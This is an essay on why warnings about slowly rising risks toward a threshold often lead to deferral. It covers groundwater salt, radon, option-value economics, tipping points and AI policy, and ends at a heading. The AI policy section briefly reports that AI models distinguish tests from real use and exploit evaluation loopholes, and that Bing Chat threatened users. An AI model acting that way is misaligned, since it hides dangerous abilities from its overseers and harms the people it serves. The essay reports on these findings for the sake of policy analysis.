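# Why Warnings About Trends Toward a Threshold Lead to Deferral, and What Makes an Audience Act

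## Briefings, trends, thresholds and deferral

Governments, companies and international bodies regularly receive warnings about dangers that build up slowly. Climate scientists report rising temperatures, financial supervisors rising debts, epidemiologists the spread of a virus, and AI researchers the growing abilities of AI models. These warnings often contain a measured quantity, the direction in which it is moving, and a level at which experts expect serious harm to begin. Sometimes the recipients act. At other times they agree that the matter is serious but leave it for later or for somebody else. Whether this form of warning encourages the delay is an open question.

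In a hypothetical case, a water agency invites the environment minister, a finance ministry official, the head of the regional water company and the mayors of four coastal towns to a meeting about salt in the groundwater. A chart shows that the salt content of the wells has risen from 25% to 40% of the danger level in five years. Everyone agrees that this is serious. They thank the agency and ask for another briefing in six months.

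A briefing is a report or meeting that informs people who have the power to act on a risk. The trend is the change in the measured quantity over time, here three percentage points a year. The threshold is the level beyond which people expect serious harm, or a required response, to begin, shown on the chart as the danger level. Deferral means accepting that the risk matters but leaving action to a later date, to more evidence or to another body, as the audience did here.

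Nobody in that room has to be foolish or cynical to keep postponing the decision. At three points a year, the wells reach the danger level in twenty years. If a pipeline from inland takes twelve years to plan and build, that is its lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. Subtracting the lead time from the expected date of crossing gives the latest start date, eight years from now. Each six-month postponement looks about as reasonable as the one before, and a single one does little harm, but sixteen in a row use up all eight years.

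### What counts as deferral

Lawmakers can defer action openly, by writing the new date into law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems. In 2026 the EU moved the deadline for eight categories of them back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as support for companies that leaves the law's main provisions in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of such systems, but still concluded that the delay only gave Brussels more time. The EU kept the duties and did not withdraw its view that these systems carry high risks.

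The finance official who wants readings from a second set of wells before spending anything is deferring to more evidence. That may be perfectly sensible. It depends on whether the official can name the readings that would settle the matter. If no result would, the request has no end, because there are always more wells. (Asking for "another briefing in six months" usually mixes a later date with more evidence, and the audience may not know which of them it is waiting for.)

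Climate politics has good examples of deferral to another body. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve arguments that accept climate change but still justify doing little about it, and groups some of them under "redirect responsibility". A board member of a car manufacturer thought that a price on CO2 would not work unless it also covered agriculture, while the Irish Farmers' Association recommended cars that emit less carbon. Either remark could be fair on its own, but together they leave nobody to act first.

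Lamb and colleagues use "delay" to cover more than deferral. It includes the arguments that climate policy costs too much and that success is no longer possible, which are closer to refusal. They drew up their list of arguments from their own expertise and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media from four countries. The list is therefore evidence that people argue this way, but it is little evidence of how often they do or whether a briefing prompted them. Lamb and colleagues also grant that these arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. Here, too, "deferral" describes what someone does with a warning and does not imply dishonesty.

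Some responses other than deferral, such as disbelief, also leave no action in the minutes but have different causes. A CIA review of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) repeats a remark attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." The book under review separates failures to detect and communicate a threat from failures by policymakers to act on a warning they received. Disbelief and deferral both belong to the second group, so a count of ignored warnings cannot show how common deferral is without evidence of what the recipients believed.

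Open refusal is another response. Suppose the head of the water company accepts the chart and announces that the company will not pay for a pipeline, now or later, because the farmers caused the problem. The mayors may dislike that answer, but they can contest it or look for other money, whereas deferral gives them nothing to contest. Real debates usually mix these responses. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) records all three, disbelief, refusal and deferral, in Washington in September 2026.

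Waiting with a trigger in place is the hardest case to tell from deferral. A trigger is a measured condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a specified action by a specified party. Suppose the meeting had agreed that the water company would close its two saltiest wells within a month of salt reaching 50%. An observer would still see salt at 40%, no wells closed and another briefing scheduled, just as in the original case. The difference is that, with a trigger, someone could already look up who will do what at which reading.

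### What the line on the chart stands for

The agency drew one line and labelled it "danger level". That line could mean several things, and the audience may well not ask which.

It could mark a threshold in nature, such as the salt content at which the region's main crop dies. Such a level exists whether or not anyone has found it, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is, a problem called threshold uncertainty. For example, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs between 1 and 1.5 °C of global warming, with a central estimate of 1.2 °C. Warming stood at about 1.35 °C when they wrote. It had already passed the central estimate by the time of an earlier edition of their report, in 2023, but they declared the tipping point reached only in 2025, after the hottest year had gone above 1.5 °C and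 a bleaching event had exposed more than 80% of the world's reefs to dangerous heat. Because the 100% is itself an estimate with a range, "40% of the danger level" can be much less exact than it looks.

The line could also be a policy target, a level that people chose. The best-known example is the 2 °C limit on global warming, which governments adopted under the UN climate convention in 2012. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues call it a political consensus about what seemed achievable and tolerable, and they point out that no scientific assessment has defended it as a safe level. Harm increases before warming reaches the limit. By the figures they cite, very hot days become about six times as frequent at 1 °C of warming and more than twenty times as frequent at 2 °C, so it is a mistake to read 1 °C as "halfway to danger". They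 also judge that the target was useful for anchoring discussion but ineffective in triggering the emission cuts it required. This may be partly because a global number leaves open how much each country must do, which they treat as a separate question of values and fairness.

A threshold in a rule works differently, because crossing it obliges somebody to act. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the condition for "systemic risk", or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, gives the number behind this condition. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps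 of a computer. The figure is a proxy for being as capable as the most advanced models, not an estimate of where harm starts. Notification is a modest step, but the rule specifies who must notify whom and by when. Because the duty also covers a model that is going to cross the threshold, a provider cannot always defer by saying that its model has not crossed it yet.

A natural limit, a policy target and a rule can coincide. For example, a water permit could require the company to stop pumping at exactly the salt level that kills the crop. More often they differ, and an audience that mistakes a policy target for a natural limit will think that everything below it is safe, while one that mistakes it for a rule will assume that somebody already has orders to act.

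### The argument and what would count against it

The suspicion that briefings of this kind lead to deferral can be set out as an argument:

1. A trend that is still short of its threshold suggests to the audience that the time to act has not yet come.
2. A warning to many recipients leaves open which of them should act.
3. So each recipient can accept the warning in full and still do nothing.

The first premise is about what people infer, which is often wrong. In the salt case, the latest date to start is when the wells reach 64% of the danger level, so a committee that waits until they reach the danger level will start twelve years too late.

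Research on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, offers a fairly clean test of this premise, because the homeowner who gets the reading is also the person who has to act. In an experiment reported in *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998), the research group of risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman sent 1,402 American homeowners a fictional news story and a made-up radiation reading for their home. Some got only the reading and the cancer risk. Others also got a chart showing a scale of readings, comparisons with other causes of death, and the level at which the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends action.

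For readings far below the action level, the chart lowered both perceived threat and intentions to act. On a scale from 4 to 20, average intentions fell from 14.7 to 12.6 among people who had read an upsetting story about nuclear waste, and from 11.8 to 9.1 among those who had read a calmer one. For a reading at twice the action level, the chart increased perceived threat, but the rise in intentions, from 14.7 to 15.8, was too small to be statistically reliable.

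That fits the premise, with large reservations. The low readings were about one two-thousandth of the action level and the risk was tiny, so the reassurance was correct. The chart combined several things, and nobody can say how much of the effect came from the action level. Homeowners also saw only a single reading, so the experiment did not test the effect of a trend. A rise from 25% to 40% in five years might frighten people whom a steady 40% would reassure.

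A reading's position on the chart also matters. In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) found in two experiments that homeowners felt more threatened when their level appeared three quarters of the way up a ladder than when the same level appeared a quarter of the way up. Intentions changed reliably in only one of the experiments. If the water agency had ended its axis at half the danger level, the 40% reading would have appeared near the top.

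Other findings count against a strong version of the premise. Johnson and Chess (2003), in *How Reassuring are Risk Comparisons to Pollution Standards and Emission Limits?*, surveyed people living within a mile of industrial sites in New Jersey. Perhaps half of them found it reassuring to hear that pollution was below an official limit. But people expressed great concern about a hypothetical case of contaminated drinking water in every version they were given, even though treatment had brought the contamination below the limit. Those who distrusted industry or government tended to doubt the limit itself, so being below a limit seems to reassure people mainly when they trust whoever set it.

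Maps have had similarly mixed effects. Slavik, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Do radon risk maps encourage residential testing behaviour?*, showed 2,000 residents of British Columbia one of nine radon maps. A news summary, *Radon risk maps prompt action in high-risk areas but may backfire* (2026), reports that the maps raised the intention to test in higher-risk areas, made no detectable difference in low-to-medium ones, and slightly lowered it among nonsmokers where the risk was lowest. One professional user of the province's map, interviewed for *Strengthening radon surveillance in British Columbia*, likewise said that people see that their region is not too bad and conclude that they need not test. An Irish experiment, *Communicating Radon Risk*, found instead that the best map increased the number of people willing to test by 72% compared with a control map, and that highlighting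 intermediate levels of risk did not reduce concern about the higher ones.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what householders say they would do. An experiment with officials would seriously weaken the first premise if those shown the rising trend with the threshold drawn in committed to action just as early as those shown the trend alone. If they committed earlier, the premise would be backwards, since drawing the threshold would prompt action rather than delay it.

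The second premise needs care because several mechanisms would produce the same silence around the table and the same inaction afterward. Diffusion of responsibility means that each party feels less bound to act because others could act too, as when a mayor assumes that the minister is dealing with the problem. It is one explanation of the bystander effect, the finding that a person is often less likely to help when others are present. Pluralistic ignorance means that each party takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, as when a mayor sees six untroubled faces and relaxes. Free-riding means knowingly leaving others to pay for a benefit that one will share, as when a mayor hopes the other towns will fund the pipeline.

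It should be possible to tell these explanations apart. A mayor who feels less responsible because others were also warned should behave differently after a private briefing. A mayor who was misled by the others' apparent calm should change course on learning that they are worried. That news may not affect a free-rider, who never doubted the danger. The premise is wrong if warning seven people moves each of them as much as warning one person alone. It also matters little where law or custom already makes clear who must act, however many people receive the warning.

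The conclusion is only that recipients *can* accept the warning and do nothing, and the case of the wells is enough to show that. Showing that briefings cause deferral would require a comparison with similar people who got no briefing, or got one in another form. Without a briefing, the minister and the mayors might have done just as little, and never asked for a second meeting either.

The evidence should therefore include cases in which warnings led to action. These are easy to miss because disasters attract inquiries, while a danger averted in time may leave little trace. George and Holl (1997) examined the gap between warning and response in conflict prevention in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* still finds that early-warning systems in this field rarely prompt timely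 political action and seldom connect to specific preventive measures. The argument would lead us to expect this, but researchers in the field were looking for failures and may have missed successes.

Successful warnings would support the argument if most of them had gone to a party that plainly had to act, or had come with a trigger. They would count against it if they concerned a trend still well short of its threshold and went to many recipients, with no one named to act and nothing agreed in advance, yet someone still acted in time. A few such cases would show that deferral is avoidable. If they were common, the form of the briefing would matter much less than the argument implies.

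## When waiting is reasonable and when it uses up the time to act

Some people who postpone a decision after a briefing are right to wait. If better evidence is coming and the measure would be hard to undo, waiting can be better than acting now, even when acting already looks worthwhile. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s, and it is a serious objection to treating every postponement as a failure. How strongly it applies depends mostly on how much time is left to act.

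### What waiting can buy

Suppose the pipeline in the salt case costs $100 million, which the region cannot recover once spent. A survey will show within a year where the salt comes from. If seawater is seeping in, the pipeline is worth $180 million to the region. If an old brine pit is leaking, workers can seal it cheaply, and the pipeline is worth only $60 million. The two sources are equally likely.

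Building now costs $100 million and brings $120 million on average, a gain of $20 million. If the region waits for the survey and builds only if the problem is seawater, it gains $80 million half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $40 million. So the region should wait unless the extra year does more than $20 million of damage.

The $20 million difference is the option value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea in environmental economics, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later set out the same kind of reasoning for firms deciding when to build a factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two versions are formally equivalent. In simplified notation:

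option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the eventual values of going ahead and of holding back, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the result of choosing now. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

However, the survey is worth nothing to the decision if the same choice is best whatever its results. Fisher notes that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting.

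### When the damage is permanent too

Arrow and Fisher wrote about land development. A developer who builds on a wild valley cannot restore it later, so keeping options open meant leaving the valley alone. Pollution is more complicated, because both the policy and the damage can be irreversible. A power company that installs scrubbers, which take sulphur out of smoke, cannot recover the money if acid rain turns out to be harmless, but a lake that has turned acid may never recover either. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that the unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait, while the irreversible damage is a reason to act early.

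Which of them outweighs the other depends on the numbers. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a government can spend $2 billion now to end emissions of a pollutant, or wait ten years to decide. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays at 2% a year.

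Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, since the benefits come to $2.5 billion. Yet waiting turns out to be better by $87 million, because half the time the government will learn that it need not spend the money. Fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | Wait ten years | $87 million |
| Pollutant decays at 1% a year | Act now | $162 million |
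| Government can recover 90% of the cost if it reverses the policy | Act now | $98 million |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | Wait ten years | $506 million |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton, and pollutant decays at 1% a year | Wait ten years | $341 million |

The milder outcomes explain the last two rows, even though a wider range of outcomes also includes worse damage. If the damage proves high, the government will act in year ten anyway. It would regret having spent the money early only if the damage proved mild, and the milder the damage, the greater the regret. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

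In a second model, he lets the government act at any moment and assumes that the pollutant never decays. Even then, under his main assumptions, the benefits must be more than twice the cost before acting is best. The economist Charles Sims likewise writes that economic irreversibility often has a larger effect than environmental irreversibility. So permanent damage alone does not justify immediate action.

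In the ten-year example, though, emissions stop on the day the government adopts the policy, and damage grows in proportion to the pollution. A government that waits suffers only the effects of ten years of extra pollution. If there is a threshold, and the measure takes years to work, the same government could lose everything the measure was meant to protect. The argument for keeping options open then favors starting the measure, because letting the trend continue, like building on the valley, cannot be undone.

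### The latest start date

The latest start date shows when that happens. In the salt case, it was eight years away. A one-year survey fits within that time and is probably worth waiting for if it could change the decision. Waiting for the same survey in year eight would make the pipeline a year late.

The indicator's level on that date depends on how it grows. Suppose it doubles every d months and the measure has a lead time of L months. The indicator is at half the threshold one doubling before the crossing, a quarter two doublings before, and 2^(−L/d) of the threshold L months before. With a doubling time of 6 months and a lead time of 24 months, four doublings remain, so work must begin when the indicator is at 1/16 of the threshold, or about 6%. If the indicator instead rises from zero at a constant rate and reaches the threshold in ten years, the same two-year lead time means work must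 begin when it is at 80% of the threshold.

| Time left before crossing | Level if doubling every six months | Level if rising steadily over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 6% | 80% |
| 18 months | 12.5% | 85% |
| 12 months | 25% | 90% |
| 6 months | 50% | 95% |

A committee that decides to act at the halfway mark would have three years to spare on the steady trend but would be eighteen months late on the doubling trend. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, which may make 6% look even safer to them.

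If the true threshold is half as high as people thought, the steady trend reaches it after five years instead of ten, while the doubling trend reaches it only six months early. For the doubling trend, an error in the growth rate can matter more than an error in the threshold. If the indicator doubles every four months instead of six, a committee that starts when it is at 1/16 of the threshold has only sixteen months for a job that takes twenty-four.

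### When nobody knows the date

The possible dates of a crossing can be spread widely around the expected date. Suppose the crossing is equally likely to come at any time from two to six years from now, and the measure takes two years. If work starts today, the measure will be ready before any possible crossing. If work starts in a year, the measure will be ready at year three, with a 25% chance that the crossing has already happened. Each further year of delay adds 25 percentage points, so after a four-year delay the measure is certain to be late.

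The expected date here is year four, so the latest start date is two years from now. A government that starts then has a 50% chance of being too late. The date is useful as a warning, but it isn't safe to wait until then.

It is possible to weigh this risk against the value of learning. Let p be the chance that the alarm is false, and suppose, generously to the case for waiting, that one year of research will settle the question completely. Acting now costs the full price of the measure, whether or not the danger is real. Waiting a year saves that price if the alarm is false, but if it is real, the delay brings a 25% chance of suffering the harm. With discounting left out, acting now is better if

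harm ÷ cost of the measure > 4p ÷ (1 − p)

If the alarm is as likely to be false as true, acting now is justified only if the harm is more than four times the cost of the measure. If there is a 90% chance that the alarm is false, the harm must be more than 36 times the cost. So waiting can easily be right when the harm is moderate and the measure is expensive, but it is much harder to defend when the harm would be very large, even if it is unlikely.

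Often there is no need to choose between the whole measure and nothing. If five of the pipeline's twelve years go on surveys, permits and land rights, the region could do that work now for a small part of the price. The remaining lead time would fall to seven years, and the latest start date for construction would move from eight years away to thirteen. The region would have bought itself time to learn. (This only works if somebody actually does the preparatory work, of course, which a promise to "look into options" does not guarantee.)

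### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, guided the report, which does not recommend particular policies.

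By one estimate, AI agents in early 2026 could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If that length kept at least tripling each year, and a safeguard took two years to put in place, work on the safeguard would have to begin when agents could handle tasks no more than a ninth as long as those experts considered dangerous.

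The case for waiting also assumes that the evidence will improve, which Bengio and colleagues give some reason to doubt. They report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Several companies have already acted without a clear answer. In 2025 they released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

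The report's contributors include people who disagree about how governments should respond. Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor were in its writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policy should not be based on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider these estimates guesses because nothing similar has happened before and there is no theory from which to calculate the probability. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record of forecasting other events.

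A forecaster's good record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

If they are right, nobody can supply the p that the formula above requires. The formula also has a second weakness, which they warn about. Even with a 99% chance that the alarm is false, it favors acting at once if the harm is more than 396 times the cost, and human extinction would exceed that threshold for almost any policy. They also argue that a democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. In their view, governments should instead adopt policies that help even if the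 risk is negligible.

A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this. The reader asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a different objection, that the evidence itself can be skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for the companies or received funding from them. A record without disasters can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle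 Challenger broke apart on its tenth launch. Governments that wait may therefore get more evidence but still not the kind they need.

Casper and colleagues also cite historical cases. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. These cases show that people can use calls for evidence to delay rules that turn out to be necessary. They are weaker evidence about any particular call for caution now, because Casper and colleagues picked debates in which the danger proved real, and the sample would have to include false alarms too.

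Their proposal is more persuasive than their historical argument. They distinguish rules on what developers may do with their AI systems from rules on how developers do it, much as a ban on a food ingredient differs from a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce the second kind of rule sooner. They list 15 measures of this second kind, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These measures close off relatively few later options, and they help produce the information that waiting is supposed to bring.

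Some object that the 15 measures would burden companies, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised the most demanding ones. Others fear that the measures would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the resulting information persuaded policymakers. That may be too hopeful about how governments use information, and they do not quantify the cost of the measures. Still, a company can stop filing a report far more easily than it can recover years of abandoned research.

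The two sides are not far apart on this kind of rule. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call on governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson also published by the institute, they list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety research among the points on which they and their opponents agree. They complain that the US federal government has still taken no concrete action on these measures. A dispute about evidence cannot easily explain that delay, which they blame on a political system with too many veto points and too much procedure.

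In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should prepare to regulate before they know whether they will need to. They recommend reporting rules, the capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and AI companies almost none of it. Their reason for preparing early, which also favours early permits for the pipeline, is that institutions take a long time to build. But they state this as an assumption and don't estimate how long it takes.

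The main disagreement is about restrictions, such as limits on which models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they want stronger reasons for it when a measure restricts people who have done no harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, so such policies are not always permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most.

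Kapoor and Narayanan would rather see governments invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their examples include better computer security for hospitals and power grids, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic biological material. These would be useful even if AI turned out to add little danger. But governments would first have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, so building resilience also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate how much, and without an estimate nobody can tell how long governments can safely wait to start.

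## How people and politicians read a gradual trend

An audience can work out a latest start date only if it reads the trend correctly. Psychologists have found several ways people misjudge slow or accelerating change, and at least one kind of chart that makes slow change harder to overlook. Most of this research measures what people perceive or say they would choose, and people who notice a trend may still not pay for a project such as a pipeline.

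### Temperatures and frozen lakes

Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze often enough for people to skate on it. An undergraduate looking for local effects of climate change found no floods or wildfires in the town, but learned that skating had declined steeply over the past century and that residents missed it. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the research group's account of the project, describes how this led the group to ask whether people notice yes-or-no data more readily than temperatures.

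*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Participants saw the winter history of a fictional town as a plot of either temperatures or the years in which the lake froze. The trend was equally strong in both plots. People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. Real lake and temperature records gave similar results.

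The average ratings differed by a reliable but modest 0.4 of a standard deviation (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

Liu and colleagues explain it with a computational model of how people look for a shift in data. Temperatures differ from year to year, so a reader has to estimate both their average and how much they vary. The reader can then mistake a slow rise for ordinary variation, since some winters are milder than others. This is less likely with the lake data, because the share of winters in which the lake freezes also determines the variation (for a share p, the variance is p(1 − p)). When frozen winters go from common to rare, the reader concludes that the share has changed, and tends to see a jump.

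In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on the year it happened. Emotional connection to a frozen lake, through skating and hockey, would not by itself lead people to agree on a date, though the researchers accept that it could play a part, as could the smaller effort of reading a simpler plot.

The lake chart works by creating an illusion, which raises the question of whether using it is honest. Liu and colleagues reply that they left nothing out and only compared datasets with equivalent trends. Every point on the chart is accurate, and in a town where people skate, the ice may matter more than the average temperature. There is also no obviously neutral alternative. If people who see the temperature chart underrate the change, that chart misleads them too, and comparing the two groups' ratings cannot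 show which group judged better.

Still, many people conclude from the lake chart that something happened in a particular year. This may do little harm to a voter who is wondering whether the climate is changing at all, but an official might look for whatever happened that year, or decide that the change is over and the town has reached a new normal. The chart also cannot be used to calculate a latest start date, because it does not show how fast the temperature is rising, and once the lake stops freezing altogether, it stays flat however warm the winters become.

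In the salt case, the agency could show the summers in which the wells were too salty to water strawberries. The mayors would then see harm already done instead of how far the salt is from the threshold, which might weaken their impression that it is too early to act. It would be fairer to print the salt readings alongside and say that the rise was steady. Whether the mayors would then act is unknown, because Liu and colleagues measured only perception and left action to future work.

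### Moving baselines and doubling curves

People also judge the present against what they are used to, which changes over time. Environmental researchers call this a shifting baseline. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied it using 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week, then compared places and seasons that had warmed or cooled by different amounts since the 1980s.

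Unusual temperatures made people talk about the weather, but the effect wore off. In the coldest weeks, people no longer remarked on unusual cold after more than five straight years of it in their county. They seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the more recent of those years.

People may have adapted, for instance by buying warmer coats. To check, Moore and colleagues examined the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold, and unusual heat in humid places, still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of exposure. So people had stopped remarking on conditions that continued to bother them.

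A baseline that moves like this can hide a slow trend almost completely. If a region warms by 0.3 °C a decade and people compare each year with the weather five years before, the difference is 0.15 °C. In fifty years the region will be 1.5 °C warmer, but the difference will still be 0.15 °C, and ordinary variation between years can easily be larger than that. Moore and colleagues calculated that, under projections with very high emissions, 26% of years this century would still seem cooler than expected.

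This was an observational study, the results for hot weather were less precise, and a tweet about the weather is a rough measure of concern. A briefing audience also has an advantage over Twitter users, because a chart shows them the reading from five years ago. They lose that advantage if each briefing reports only the change since the last one, which in the salt case would be a rise of one and a half points every time.

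Accelerating trends lead to a different error, exponential growth bias. People extend a curve that doubles at regular intervals as if it were much closer to a straight line. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people such series as numbers or graphs and asked them to continue them by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their answers.

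In the earlier example, an indicator doubles every six months, and the measure has to start when the indicator reaches about 6% of the threshold. Someone who has just watched it go from 3% to 6%, and assumes it will keep rising by three percentage points every six months, will expect it to cross the threshold in fifteen years. They will think they can wait thirteen years to start work that has to start that day.

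Correcting the bias can change opinions. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports studies run in the United States in March 2020. Participants who were told to avoid the bias gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more supportive of social distancing. Such support is closer to action than a rating of a chart, but it was expressed in a survey and doesn't show who stayed at home.

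### The dispute over "tipping points"

Since 2005, climate scientists have also tried to make gradual warming feel urgent by warning of "tipping points", thresholds beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the term attracts attention without leading to action.

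They give two main reasons. People are most likely to act in advance on threats that seem fairly certain and close, but tipping points are uncertain and global. Democracies also tend to change policy after an event that everyone recognises as a crisis. Grist, a climate news site, gives the example of New York, which spent heavily on adapting to climate change after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. An ice sheet, however, can pass the point of no return without anyone noticing at the time.

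The uncertainty is very large in some cases. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents anywhere between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming. In some climate models, the currents collapse in one run and survive in another with identical emissions, so there may be no single threshold to find. (Laboratory games with uncertain thresholds test more directly whether this sort of ignorance stops people from acting together.)

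Kopp and colleagues also worry that people mistake the 1.5 °C policy target for a tipping point. Interviews and surveys suggest that this kind of confusion was common even among participants in the 2017 climate negotiations. If people expect a catastrophe at 1.5 °C and see nothing dramatic when warming passes it, they may stop believing scientists.

The direct evidence on how audiences react is thin, and Kopp and colleagues present most of these claims as hypotheses to test. They cite a British survey in which people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts about whether society could respond effectively. They also cite an experiment in which some participants read about gradual climate change and others about tipping points. The groups did not differ reliably in how controllable they thought climate change was, which counts against both the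 hope that the term "tipping point" motivates people and the fear that it paralyses them.

Tim Lenton, who co-wrote an influential 2008 paper on tipping points, told Grist that Kopp and colleagues had misrepresented efforts to clarify the term. He said that readers could get the false impression that tipping points do not exist, and that in his experience the framing can help people understand the risks. His reply answers the criticism that the term confuses people better than the criticism that it does not lead to action, because his experience of explaining the term is weak evidence of whether people then act.

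Other tipping researchers have accepted part of the criticism. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) agree that the existing definitions cause confusion. They fear that the idea could fall from favour if people apply it too loosely, as happened to catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became fashionable in the 1970s. They propose defining a tipping *event* instead, as a lasting transition that is out of proportion to its driver and that a self-amplifying process sustains.

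They also point out that a system can tip long after crossing a threshold, avoid tipping if it crosses only temporarily, or tip without crossing one at all. A sudden change in a data series, such as an apparent jump in a lake chart, generally does not show where the threshold is. Their definition is clearer than the older ones, but it requires the system to have settled into its new state. Nobody can confirm a tipping event from observed data until it is over, so the definition is more useful for research than for warnings.

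In *An Up-HILL Battle*, Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, found no evidence in earlier research that talk of tipping points makes people see more risk, feel more able to respond or do more. Their work with British government officials also showed that the terminology confuses people who work on policy, who find it hard to respond to dramatic language without knowing how strong the evidence is.

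However, in their focus groups with 29 Met Office staff, emotional reactions depended less on the terms than on the context, including what people assumed about timing and likelihood. If officials react the same way, replacing "tipping points" with "potential surprises", a phrase Kopp and colleagues favour, may not achieve much. Another of their suggestions seems more useful, which is that anyone who brings tipping points into policy should specify what each body would do if, and only if, it knew one was about to be crossed. For most of the proposed tipping points, they find no such action apart from faster emission cuts and large-scale geoengineering.

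### Politicians' choices

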